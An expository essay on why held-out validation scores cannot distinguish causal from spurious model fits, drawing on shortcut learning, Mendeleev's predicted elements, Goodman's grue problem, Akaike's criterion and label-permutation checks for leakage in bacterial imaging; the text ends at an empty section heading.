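# Overfitting versus genuine learning: why validation scores cannot tell a causal fit from a spurious one

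## What a held-out score measures and what it leaves open

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a prediction rule, or model, to examples instead of writing the rule by hand. Most commonly, each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it or a patient's record with a diagnosis. Developers usually set aside some labelled examples before training, then run the trained model on them. The fraction it labels correctly is the held-out score. Some people call it a validation score while it still guides their choices and a test score when it is the last check, but it is calculated the same way in both cases.

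Testing a model on held-out examples works well for catching overfitting, where the model fits accidents of its training examples and so performs worse on new examples from the same source. A high held-out score doesn't establish that the model has learned how the labels come about, though people often take it as a sign of this. The model may have learned that, but it could score just as high by relying on a correlation that happens to hold in both the training and held-out examples, because the score only estimates performance on new examples from the same source.

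### Training error, expected error and the guarantee

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) presents the standard set-up. A source produces pairs of inputs and labels, (X, Y), from an unknown probability distribution. The pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same source. A model h assigns a label h(X) to every input. Its training error is the share of training examples on which h(X) differs from Y. Its expected error is the probability that h(X) differs from Y for a fresh pair from the source. Accuracy is one minus error. A developer wants a low expected error but can calculate only the training error during training.

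The gap between training error and error on new data can be very wide. Seldin's example is a rule that looks up the most similar training example and copies its label. This rule never errs on the training set, even if the labels are coin flips, because each example is most similar to itself. The gap comes from selection, which Seldin compares to asking a crowd of archers to shoot once each and sending the one with the best shot to a competition. If the crowd contains enough poor archers, the one chosen is quite likely a poor archer who got lucky.

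Held-out examples remove this bias because they played no part in the choice of the model. For a fixed model, each of them is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the expected error, and the held-out error is the average of n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays:

P(|held-out error − expected error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 for n = 10,000. With 10,000 independent test items, the measured accuracy is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the model's true accuracy at 95% confidence. With 1,000 items, the margin is 4.3 points. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) solves the formula for the size of the test set instead. A margin of ten points at 95% confidence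 takes 185 items, while a margin of one point at 99% confidence takes 26,492. The bound is conservative, and *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that it becomes extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, where other inequalities give tighter bounds.

The formula depends only on whether each answer was right, so it holds for a rule with two coefficients and for a network with billions of them. This makes the check widely useful, but it also means the check cannot show how a model arrives at its answers.

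The guarantee has two conditions, and both often fail in practice. The first is that nobody used the held-out items to choose the model. Seldin insists that what matters here is how a dataset is used, whatever it is called. A developer who compares several methods on the "test set" and keeps the winner has used that set to select a model, so the winner's score is biased in its favour. The second condition is that future inputs come from the same source as the held-out items. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The inequality gives no error margin for data from any other source.

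*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but that model rankings carry over surprisingly well. Researchers built an image collection, ImageNot, to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, trained the main ImageNet-era network designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. This result is useful for choosing a network design, but it is weaker evidence about any particular trained model, because the networks in that comparison could learn the new data's correlations afresh.

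### What cross-validation adds

When data are scarce, developers usually use cross-validation to avoid setting a large part aside. They split the data into K parts, called folds, train a model on all but one, and score it on the fold left out. They repeat this for each fold and average the scores. With K = 10, each example is used nine times for training and once for testing. Developers often run this procedure for several settings, then train a final model on all the data using the setting that scored best.

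Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed in *Cross-validation* that, at least for linear regression, the cross-validation average is a rather poor estimate of the expected error of the final model, the one fitted to the actual training data. It is a better estimate of the average error of all the models that the same procedure would produce on other training sets of the same size. For ordinary least-squares regression with normally distributed noise, they proved the stronger result that, given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's own error. Cross-validating a second dataset with the same inputs and freshly drawn labels would therefore estimate that error equally well.

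The usual error bars for cross-validation are also too narrow, because each example is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors in different folds correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Cross-validation also typically overestimates the error somewhat, because each fold's model trains on less than the full data, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains. Seldin describes the standard procedure as a heuristic that has no theoretical guarantees but is fairly robust.

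Larger samples or better intervals can ease these problems of precision, but they cannot show what the model relies on. All K folds come from one pool of data, so a correlation that runs through the whole pool is present in every fold.

### An example: cows and camels

Suppose a developer wants to separate photographs of cows from those of camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a simple rule could use either the animal's shape or the background. Real classifiers do learn from backgrounds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on pasture but fail when the cow stands on a beach. The numbers below are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

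In a collection where both cues always match the label, every cow has a cow's shape and stands on grass, and every camel has a camel's shape and stands on sand. A rule based on shape and a rule based on background both score 100% on the training set, on any held-out set from the collection, and on every cross-validation fold. Adding a million photographs from the same source would not change either score.

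If the background matches the animal in 99% of cases and shape is still always right, a test set of 1,000 photographs holds about ten that could separate the rules. The background rule scores about 99%, and a perfect shape rule would score 100%, but no real model reads shapes perfectly. If blur makes the shape rule wrong on one photograph in a hundred, both rules score about 99%, and they can be told apart only by checking which photographs each got wrong. A smaller test set may contain no cows on sand or camels on grass at all. With 100 photographs, the chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

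In the third version the shape is harder to make out, because many of the animals are far away or half hidden. Shape gives the right label 90% of the time and background 95%, so the background rule now has the higher held-out score by five points. Testing on more photographs makes this difference more certain, since with 10,000 of them the margins of 1.4 points around the two scores no longer overlap. Giving the learner both cues does not help either. If cows and camels are equally common and the cues go wrong independently of each other, the odds are 19 to 9 that the background is right when the two disagree. The most accurate rule based on these two cues is therefore to follow the background every time.

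Someone then cuts out each animal and pastes it onto grass or sand, chosen by coin toss. The background now matches the label half the time, so the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%. The shape rule stays at 90%, as long as the pasting leaves the outlines intact. A test on inputs chosen to reveal one particular dependence is called a stress test. It works here because someone suspected the background and knew how to change it without changing the animal.

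Whether the background rule is a mistake depends on where the model will be used. If every photograph the model will ever see comes from the original source, the background rule makes five fewer errors per hundred than the shape rule, and the developer should probably use it. It is a mistake if the model will be used in a place where cows walk on beaches. The held-out score contains no information about where the model will be used.

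### The general argument

The first version of the example generalizes to any two rules h and g that agree on everything the source produces, so that P(h(X) = g(X)) = 1. On a sample of any size from the source, h and g get the same items right. Their training scores are therefore equal, as are their held-out scores and any other statistic calculated from their answers.

If the two rules disagree on an item with a small probability d, their expected accuracies differ by at most d. A sample of n items contains nd disagreements on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − d)ⁿ. Collecting more data from the same source raises n, but raising d would help much more. That requires data from a source where the cues coincide less often.

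Since the scores cannot settle which rule a learner ends up with, the rule depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by training a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the objects to other positions, so it had learned position. A convolutional network could not have learned position from the same training pictures, because its architecture makes it treat an object the same way wherever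 it appears.

Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score equally on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. This can happen even when the models share an architecture.

### Four things people call "not really learning"

Critics who say a model "has not really learned" its task may mean quite different failures, and held-out data can reveal only some of them.

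The clearest demonstration that a model can fit noise is by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced all the training labels with random ones, so there was no real pattern to learn. They then trained standard image networks on it without adjusting the settings. One network, a small version of the Inception design, still reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but it scored 9.78% on the test data, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and otherwise the same set-up, it also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test data. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

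The training score was identical for a network that had memorised random labels and one that had learned a real pattern, but their held-out scores differed. The experiment is better known for the puzzle it created. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that classical theory derives its guarantees from the limited flexibility of the models a learner can choose from, and networks that can fit random labels are not limited in this way. Statisticians used to read a perfect fit to the training data as a symptom of overfitting, yet it is compatible with good performance on new data, and nobody has fully explained why. Measuring the held-out error doesn't depend on an explanation, because Hoeffding's inequality requires only a fixed model and fresh data, however flexible the model is.

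A held-out score can also mislead when the model has already seen the test items. If the training data contained copies or near copies of them, the model can score well by memorizing. This is one form of leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the model, or the people who choose it, before the test. The random-label network, for example, would score very well on a test set made of its own training examples. The held-out score fails here only because the items were not really held out, and fresh items from the same source would reveal the problem.

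A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and still works on held-out data from the same source, so a held-out score does not expose it. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that does not come from the relation of interest and can vanish when circumstances change. For example, a rule that tells cows from camels by the background does not depend on memorised photographs, and it would do just as well on new photographs from the same source. A shortcut fails only after a distribution shift, that is, when the model is applied to data from a source that differs from the one it trained on.

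The last complaint is that a model reaches the same answers by another mechanism, and it can apply even to models that hold up under any ordinary shift. The mechanism is the process that produces an outcome and determines what would happen if part of it changed. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the ideal gas law as an example. The law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It predicts well, even when an experimenter compresses or heats the gas, but it leaves out the molecules whose motion produces the pressure. A molecular simulation would give nearly the same answers over a wide range of conditions. To find a difference, one would have to test conditions where the law breaks down, such as very high pressures, or look at how each calculation works. Whether the difference is a defect depends on what the model is for, and it may not matter to an engineer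 filling gas bottles.

### Several meanings of "spurious"

Statistics defines "spurious" differently from the sense given above. There, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third variable produces both correlated variables (Bell and Wang, 2024, *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*). By that definition, the correlation between bright nights and large tides is spurious, since both follow the phase of the moon. It is still dependable, and someone without a tide table could use it to predict large tides.

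Bell and Wang analysed 65 machine-learning papers and found that authors rarely keep to the statistical meaning of "spurious". Some call a correlation spurious when it seems irrelevant to the task, some when it fails to hold in new data, some when a human would not use it, and some when relying on it does harm. A correlation can meet one of these definitions and not another. For example, a cue in an X-ray that no radiologist has noticed might hold in every hospital, and it would then be spurious only to those who want the model to see as humans do. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness reflects what the developer wants and is rarely a property of the data alone. That seems right for the cows and camels, where whether the background rule counted as spurious depended on where the model would be used.

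Researchers have proposed formal definitions, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has not agreed on one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a precise definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. This definition fits the third version of the animal example, in which shape identifies the animal correctly only 90% of the time and the background resolves some of the remaining uncertainty.

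This definition does not fit the first version, where the shape completely determines the label. The background adds no further information there, so the definition does not count it as spurious, even though a model that relies on it will fail on a cow on a beach. The same problem arises with the star and moon pictures. The looser definition, an association that can vanish when circumstances change, covers these cases too, but it leaves open which circumstances count.

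### Two meanings of "causal fit"

When people call a model's fit causal rather than spurious, they sometimes mean that the model uses features that cause the label. The person who labelled the photographs looked at the animal and wrote "cow", so the animal's shape helped cause the label and the grass did not.

At other times they mean that the model gives correct answers about interventions. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes by itself. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says that causal understanding requires a model to track P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y when somebody sets X to x, as well as P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to be x. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) illustrate the difference with storks in *Causal Foundation Models*. European regions with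 more storks tend to have higher birth rates, so a model can predict birth rates from stork numbers quite well, but it would be a poor guide to the effect of importing storks. More data of the same kind would not necessarily help, because observation alone does not in general determine the effects of interventions, a standard result that *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) restates.

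The stork model fails in both senses, but a model can fail in one and not the other. Stith and colleagues mention doctors who give an intensive treatment mainly to high-risk patients. In an invented example, half the patients are at high risk. The treatment lowers their death rate from 40% to 30%, and that of low-risk patients from 10% to 5%. Doctors treat 90% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the others. As a result, 27.5% of the treated patients die, compared with only 13% of the untreated. Yet treating everyone would lower the overall death rate to 17.5%, and treating no one would raise it to 25%.

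A model that predicts death from treatment alone uses a feature that causally affects the outcome. Its predictions, a 27.5% risk of death for treated patients and 13% for untreated patients, would be accurate on held-out patients from the same hospital. But anyone who reads the difference as the effect of the treatment will conclude that a life-saving treatment kills people.

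## Mendeleev's predicted elements: why a successful prediction counts as evidence

Philosophers of science debated the value of held-out data long before machine learning existed, using the terms "prediction" and "accommodation". A theory accommodates a fact that its author already knew when proposing it, and predicts a fact that came to light only afterwards. Predictivism is the view that predicted facts support a theory more strongly than accommodated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the 1840s, when William Whewell argued that a theory could not correctly predict something surprising by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to impressing the ignorant. The best-known test case is the periodic table.

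### The table and its gaps

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published his first periodic table in 1869. He ordered the elements by atomic weight and arranged them so that chemically similar ones lined up. He left gaps where the pattern required an unknown element, and marked three of them with question marks and the atomic weights 45, 68 and 70. By 1871, when the table held 62 known elements, he had given these three elements provisional names and described them in some detail. Chemists later found all three: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, give the elements' atomic weights as 69.2, 44.6 and 72.

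Mendeleev said he predicted an element's atomic weight by averaging the weights of its four neighbours in the table. He demonstrated this on selenium, whose weight he already knew. Its neighbours, sulphur (32), arsenic (75), bromine (80) and tellurium (127.5), average 78.6, and the accepted value was about 79. This is close to leave-one-out validation, although Mendeleev had drawn up the table with selenium in it. He did not always follow the method. It gives 70.9 for gallium, but he published "about 69" without explaining why, and the first accepted value was 69.35. Some of his success therefore came from judgement that nobody can now reconstruct.

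### Did the predictions deserve more weight?

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, and Peter Lipton, in a 1991 book, both used this episode to support predictivism. By their account, chemists were lukewarm about the table when it accommodated some sixty elements but became enthusiastic after two predicted elements were discovered, and the Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882. Maher argued that the first two discoveries raised the number of elements that fitted the table only from 62 to 64, which is too small a change to explain why chemists became so much more confident about the third predicted element, germanium. He concluded that the two counted for more because Mendeleev had predicted them.

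The historical evidence for this change of attitude is thin. The medal citation, which Scerri and Worrall quote in full, honours Mendeleev jointly with Lothar Meyer, who had essentially the same table but predicted no new elements. It praises the regularity among known elements and mentions neither gallium nor scandium. Akeroyd (2003), in a reply also called *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, objects that Scerri and Worrall put too much weight on this omission.

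The historian Stephen Brush had better evidence for the traditional story. He read the chemistry journals and textbooks of the period and found that mentions of the periodic law rose sharply after the discovery of gallium. He thought many chemists gave a predicted element more weight than an accommodated one, but "not thirty-one times as much", which is what it would take for two predictions to outweigh 62 accommodations. Scerri and Worrall dispute even this weaker claim. A striking prediction would attract attention whether or not it was better evidence, so the rise in mentions doesn't show that chemists gave predictions more weight.

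The popular account also leaves out Mendeleev's failures. The historian William Brock lists nine later predictions, of which five succeeded and four failed. In 1904 Mendeleev calculated an atomic weight of 0.17 for "newtonium", the supposed substance of the ether, but no element lighter than hydrogen exists. He also expected gallium to melt between the melting points of indium (about 155°C) and aluminium (660°C), but it melts at 30°C. Many of the failures were discovered too late to affect what chemists thought in 1882, but they do affect how much the three famous successes prove. Someone who counts only those three is selecting predictions after seeing which ones succeeded. A held-out score avoids this mistake because it includes the failures too.

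### Whether the date matters

Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium by spectroscopy, without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction, so he could have found it in 1868, before the table existed. Scerri and Worrall think it would be bizarre if the earlier date made gallium weaker evidence for the table. On their view, how much a fact supports a theory depends on whether anyone used it to settle some part of the theory, not on when it was discovered. A fact that the theorist knew but did not use in this way counts as much as a later discovery. Machine learning researchers assume the same when they test a model on held-out examples, which usually exist before training starts.

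Argon illustrates the difference. In 1895 Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay presented the new gas to the Royal Society. Its atomic weight was about 40, and the table had no place for an element of that weight. They suggested that argon might be a mixture of 93.3% of an element weighing 37 and 6.7% of an element weighing 82. Both elements would fit the table, and the average comes to 40 because they chose the percentages to give that result. The idea had no other support, and nobody took it up.

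Chemists eventually added a new group to the table for argon and its relatives. They did this after the fact as well, but it could have failed, because the new gases had to fit one to a row and all in one column without disturbing the pattern among the other elements. The new group also led Ramsay to expect a gas of atomic weight 20, and in 1898 he and Morris Travers found neon. Scerri and Worrall find no sign that chemists valued predicting neon more than accommodating argon.

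*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that data known before a theory are safer evidence than data it predicted, because people are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated them. An experimenter who knows what an eminent theorist expects may be tempted to find it. Lecoq de Boisbaudran first maintained that gallium differed significantly from Mendeleev's description, then changed his mind. Scerri and Worrall think it extremely unlikely that he adjusted his results, but measurements made before the prediction could not have been influenced by it at all.

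Maher has a stronger argument that does not depend on Mendeleev, a thought experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One person watches 99 coin tosses, which show no visible pattern, then recites the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 outcomes in advance, also ending with heads, and the first 99 predictions are correct. Both people now have the same theory and the same evidence, but most of us would trust only the second person about the last toss. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 in 10³⁰, so the second person very probably has a reliable method.

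The philosopher Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. There is then little or no difference between the two people, because anyone can see the pattern. In the original version, the successful predictions were evidence of a connection that we could not see. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that Maher's account, properly analysed, gives the order of events no scientific significance of its own. That seems right, but predictions are still useful whenever we cannot check how somebody arrived at a theory.

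Colin Howson attacked the extreme view that facts used in building a theory never support it. Suppose an urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion, and 300 of 1,000 draws with replacement come up black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black is built from the draws, yet the draws support it strongly.

Howson also explained why predictions can seem to carry extra weight. Suppose two theories start out equally probable. One entails some fact outright, while the other has an adjustable quantity that must be set to match the fact. Setting the quantity makes the second theory more specific, so it cannot become more probable and usually becomes less so. The theory that predicted the fact therefore tends to end up more probable, but its advantage comes from the starting probabilities and would be the same if everyone had known the fact all along.

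### The risk of fitting noise

Lipton worried that someone who knows the facts may bend a theory to fit them without noticing. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, made this worry precise for noisy data. They imagined two scientists. Annie Accommodator has all the data before she proposes a theory, while Penny Predictor bases hers on part of the same data and then predicts the rest accurately. They asked whether we should expect Penny's theory to predict new data better than Annie's.

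Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = 2x, and the measurement errors alternate between +1 and −1. For x = 1 to 6, the measured values of y are 3, 3, 7, 7, 11 and 11. A polynomial of degree five can fit all six points perfectly, but it fits the errors along with the relation.

Penny sees only the first four points. If she overfits them in the same way, with a cubic through all four, her curve predicts −5 and −37 for the last two points, where both measurements are 11. A straight line fitted to the same four points predicts 9 and 10.6. Penny cannot have fitted the errors in the last two points, because she has not seen them. If her predictions for those points are close, that is also evidence that she did not overfit the first four, because an overfitted curve would probably have missed.

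This reasoning favours Penny only when we do not know what the theories are or how the scientists built them. If both scientists propose the same theory, how they reached it makes no difference to how well it will predict. If the theories differ but we can inspect both and calculate how prone each is to overfitting, knowing how the scientists reached them adds nothing either. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often scientists lack this knowledge.

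### Akaike's criterion

The calculation they had in mind comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober applied it in 1994 to the curve-fitting problem, the question of how closely a curve should follow noisy data. A model in their sense is a family of curves with adjustable parameters, such as all straight lines. The best-fitting member of a family M is written L(M). Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, this score is an unbiased estimate of the family's predictive accuracy:

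log P(data | L(M)) − k

The first term is the log-likelihood, which is higher the better the curve fits, and k is the number of adjustable parameters.

The reason for subtracting k is easiest to see when the errors are normally distributed with variance 1 and the family contains the true curve. Each adjustable parameter lets the best-fitting curve fit some of the noise, which raises the log-likelihood of the original data by half a unit on average. Fresh measurements have different noise, so fitting the old noise lowers their log-likelihood by half a unit on average. The log-likelihood of the original data therefore overstates how well the curve will fit new data by an average of one unit per parameter.

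With errors of this kind, the log-likelihood is a constant minus half the sum of the squared errors. The table gives the log-likelihood for the six points above, without the constant, which is the same for all three families. The fifth column gives the expected total squared error if we measured y again at the same six values of x, with new errors of variance 1.

| Family | k | Squared error on the data | Akaike score | Expected squared error on new measurements | Prediction at x = 7 |
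|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 64 | −33.0 | 76 | 7 |
| Straight line | 2 | 5.5 | −4.7 | 6.5 | 13.4 |
| Degree-five polynomial | 6 | 0 | −6.0 | 12 | −49 |

The polynomial fits the data perfectly, but the straight line has the best score and would predict new measurements best. The constant has fewer parameters than the line, but its poor fit outweighs that advantage. In this example, the score serves the same purpose as a held-out test without setting any data aside.

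The last column shows a limit that the two methods share. At x = 7 the true value is 14, so the line is nearly right and the polynomial is off by 63. The difference of 1.3 between their scores does not indicate this, because Akaike's criterion estimates accuracy on more data of the same kind, and none of the data came from x = 7. The line is accurate there because the true relation happens to stay straight. If the relation levelled off just after x = 6, the six points would be the same, but the line would be wrong at x = 7 too.

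### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman described a case of this sort that involves no noise, using a word he invented, "grue". A thing that someone examines before a certain time t is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. An emerald therefore doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

Suppose people have examined 1,000 emeralds before t and found them all green, which means they are all grue too. If we put 800 in a training set and 200 in a test set, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both score 100% on each set and on every cross-validation fold. Sorting the emeralds by date and testing on the latest 200 gives the same result, because those were also examined before t. The two hypotheses disagree only about emeralds not examined before t, and no split of the 1,000 can put one of those in the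 test set.

One green emerald first examined after t would refute the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, but for every later date there is another version of the hypothesis that fits everything seen so far.

Successful predictions like Mendeleev's cannot separate the green and grue hypotheses either. Someone who had believed from the start that emeralds are grue would have correctly predicted the colour of every emerald observed before t. Akaike's criterion also scores the two hypotheses equally because, once t is fixed, neither has an adjustable parameter and both give the observed colours probability 1.

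Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, splits the problem into two questions. One is what difference the observed emeralds make between the two generalisations, and the other is what difference they make between two predictions about the next emerald. For the generalisations, Bayes' theorem gives a short answer:

P(all green | data) / P(all grue | data) = P(all green) / P(all grue) × P(data | all green) / P(data | all grue)

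The last fraction is 1 because both hypotheses imply the observed colours, so observing a thousand emeralds, or a million, leaves the odds unchanged. Anyone who thinks the green hypothesis is far more probable must have thought so before seeing any emeralds.

### Attempts to rule out grue

Most people first object that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need to mention a date to define "green", because for them it would mean "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

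Goodman's own solution was to project entrenched words, meaning those that people have often projected in the past. "Green" has a long record of such use, and "grue" has none. Entrenchment describes our practice well, and Goodman allowed new scientific terms to inherit some of it from older ones. But it is a less convincing reason to expect green emeralds after t. Every past success with "green" would also have been a success with "grue" if anyone had used the word, so we can't tell from those successes whether people were right to choose "green".

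Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, appealed to similarity. He argued that two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, so green things, unlike grue things, form a natural kind. He held that we have an innate ability to recognize such kinds, presumably a product of natural selection, and that science gradually replaces it with better standards of similarity. But all of that selection took place before t. An animal that sorted fruit by grue would have eaten the same fruit as one that sorted by green, and would have left as many offspring. Quine knew he was using induction to explain why induction works, but he accepted this circularity because he thought philosophy had no standpoint outside science.

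Whether green or grue is the simpler hypothesis depends on the language we use. "All emeralds are green" is shorter than any English sentence that spells out grue, but in the language of grue and bleen, the grue hypothesis is the shorter one. Parameter counts also depend on which families of curves we choose to compare, although they seem more objective because renaming the variables does not change how many independent quantities a family can adjust. If we treat t as adjustable, grue has one more parameter than green, but a speaker of the other language could describe a family of "green" hypotheses with an adjustable t and count the extra parameter against green instead. A preference for simplicity may well be sound, but observing emeralds does not show us which language to measure it in. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that this problem affects any account of how to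 draw conclusions from evidence, including accounts that use no formal measure.

In practice, people rule out grue with knowledge from outside the sample. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in them absorb some colours of light, and no known part of that process depends on when someone first looks at them. This does not solve Goodman's puzzle, because a sceptic could rewrite optics in terms of grue as well, but investigators can still use such knowledge to decide which changes are worth worrying about.

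Xenon, a noble gas like argon, provides a real example. Until 1962, every test had supported the claim that xenon does not react. On 23 March that year, Neil Bartlett combined it with platinum hexafluoride. A grue-like hypothesis that xenon would start reacting on that date would have been correct, but only by luck, because xenon reacted as a result of the new reagent. If chemists had kept testing xenon with only the old reagents, every new test would have confirmed that it was inert.

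## Test answers seen in training: bacterial diagnosis and language-model benchmarks

A held-out score means little if the model can answer the held-out items from memory. This form of leakage occurs in laboratory studies that take thousands of measurements from a few dozen samples and in tests of language models trained on much of the web.

### Thousands of bacteria from ten strains

Several research groups want to identify bacteria, and their resistance to antibiotics, from microscope images or from Raman spectra, which record how a sample scatters laser light. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) lists published studies of bacteria and other cells that used these techniques and reported accuracy near 100%. The studies had thousands to hundreds of thousands of images or spectra, but these came from far fewer original samples, often only tens.

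Suppose a laboratory grows ten strains, five resistant and five susceptible, and photographs 1,000 bacteria of each. A developer shuffles the 10,000 photographs and keeps 2,000 for testing, so each strain has about 800 photographs in the training set and 200 in the test set. Bacteria of one strain may look alike for reasons unrelated to resistance, such as their shape or the day they were photographed. A network that recognises the ten strains and has memorised which five are resistant will classify nearly all the test photographs correctly, but it will have no basis for classifying an eleventh strain.

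The usual error margin doesn't apply here because the photographs are not independent. With 2,000 independent items, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a claim about new strains, the laboratory has only ten independent items, and the same formula gives 43 points.

The standard remedy is to put a strain's photographs either all in the training set or all in the test set. Wadduwage and colleagues cite a study of layered optical scans in which splitting by image instead of by subject inflated accuracy by up to 30%. But a laboratory with ten strains can spare very few for testing, so Wadduwage and colleagues propose a different check.

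### Shuffling the labels and retraining

The check starts from the assumption that the label has nothing to do with how the bacteria look. If that is true, any other way of calling five of the ten strains "resistant" should be about as easy to learn as the true one. The researcher therefore reassigns the labels among whole strains, so that all photographs of a strain still share a label. They train a new model on the relabelled data and measure its accuracy on test photographs relabelled in the same way. They repeat this for every possible assignment, of which there are 252 for five strains out of ten, or for a random sample of them. The p-value is the share of assignments that the models learn at least as well as the true one:

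p = (assignments with accuracy ≥ accuracy on the true labels) / (all assignments)

In the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, every photograph got its own random label, and held-out accuracy fell to the level of guessing. In the bacterial test, held-out accuracy can stay high because a model that recognises the strains has only ten labels to memorise.

Wadduwage and colleagues first tried the check on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. A small convolutional network put 98.5% of new images in the right group, but the p-value was 0.91 because other groupings of the digits were just as easy to learn. The network had learned to recognise each digit and memorised its group. When the researchers rotated the digits 0 to 4 by about 45 degrees, giving that group a common feature, accuracy rose only to 99.9%, but the p-value fell to 0.008, or 2 in 252.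 It can hardly go lower, because swapping the names of the two groups leaves the task unchanged.

They then applied the check to two public collections of bacterial data. The table shows one network for each task.

| Task | Strains or isolates | Possible assignments | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant or susceptible (microscopy) | 10 | 252 | 72.0% | 0.31 |
| Gram-positive or Gram-negative (microscopy) | 10 | 120 | 76.1% | 0.34 |
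| *Acinetobacter baumannii* or *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (microscopy) | 9 | 126 | 77.0% | 0.048 |
| Treatable with penicillin or meropenem (Raman) | 15 | 6,435 | 80.1% | 0.015 |
| Methicillin-resistant or susceptible *Staphylococcus aureus* (Raman) | 5 | 10 | 80.2% | 0.80 |

All five accuracies are close together and well above the 50% expected by chance, but the p-values differ widely. In the first task, nearly a third of the arbitrary groupings did at least as well as the true one. A second network, trained from scratch, reached 79.9% on that task, but 61% of the arbitrary groupings matched it.

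None of these models scored near 100%. Wadduwage and colleagues infer that some of the near-perfect published models probably have the same problem, but they did not retest those models to check.

The bacteria may carry a signal even when the p-value is high. With five *Staphylococcus* isolates there are only ten assignments, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1 however clear the signal is. The p-value also depends on the network. On the penicillin and meropenem task, a simple network had a p-value of 0.105 and an improved one had 0.001, although their accuracies differed by less than three points. On the digits rotated by 45 degrees, a small vision transformer had a p-value of 0.34 although the cue was certainly present.

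A low p-value may not be evidence that a model has learned a genuine causal relationship, although the researchers describe it that way. In one of their own experiments, they gave a reddish tint to pictures from five of ten classes of clothing. With a strong tint, accuracy reached 100% and the p-value fell to 0.004, even though the tint had nothing to do with clothing. If a laboratory had photographed all its resistant strains under a slightly redder lamp, a model that detected the redder light would pass in the same way. A pass shows that the model can detect a difference between the groups beyond the differences between individual strains.

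The statistical method comes from randomised experiments, where a low p-value supports a causal conclusion because the experimenter assigned the treatment at random. Resistance was not assigned at random to these bacteria, so anything correlated with it in the collection could explain a pass. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a related warning from cancer research, where many randomly chosen sets of genes predict patients' survival with highly significant p-values.

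### Leakage in seventeen fields

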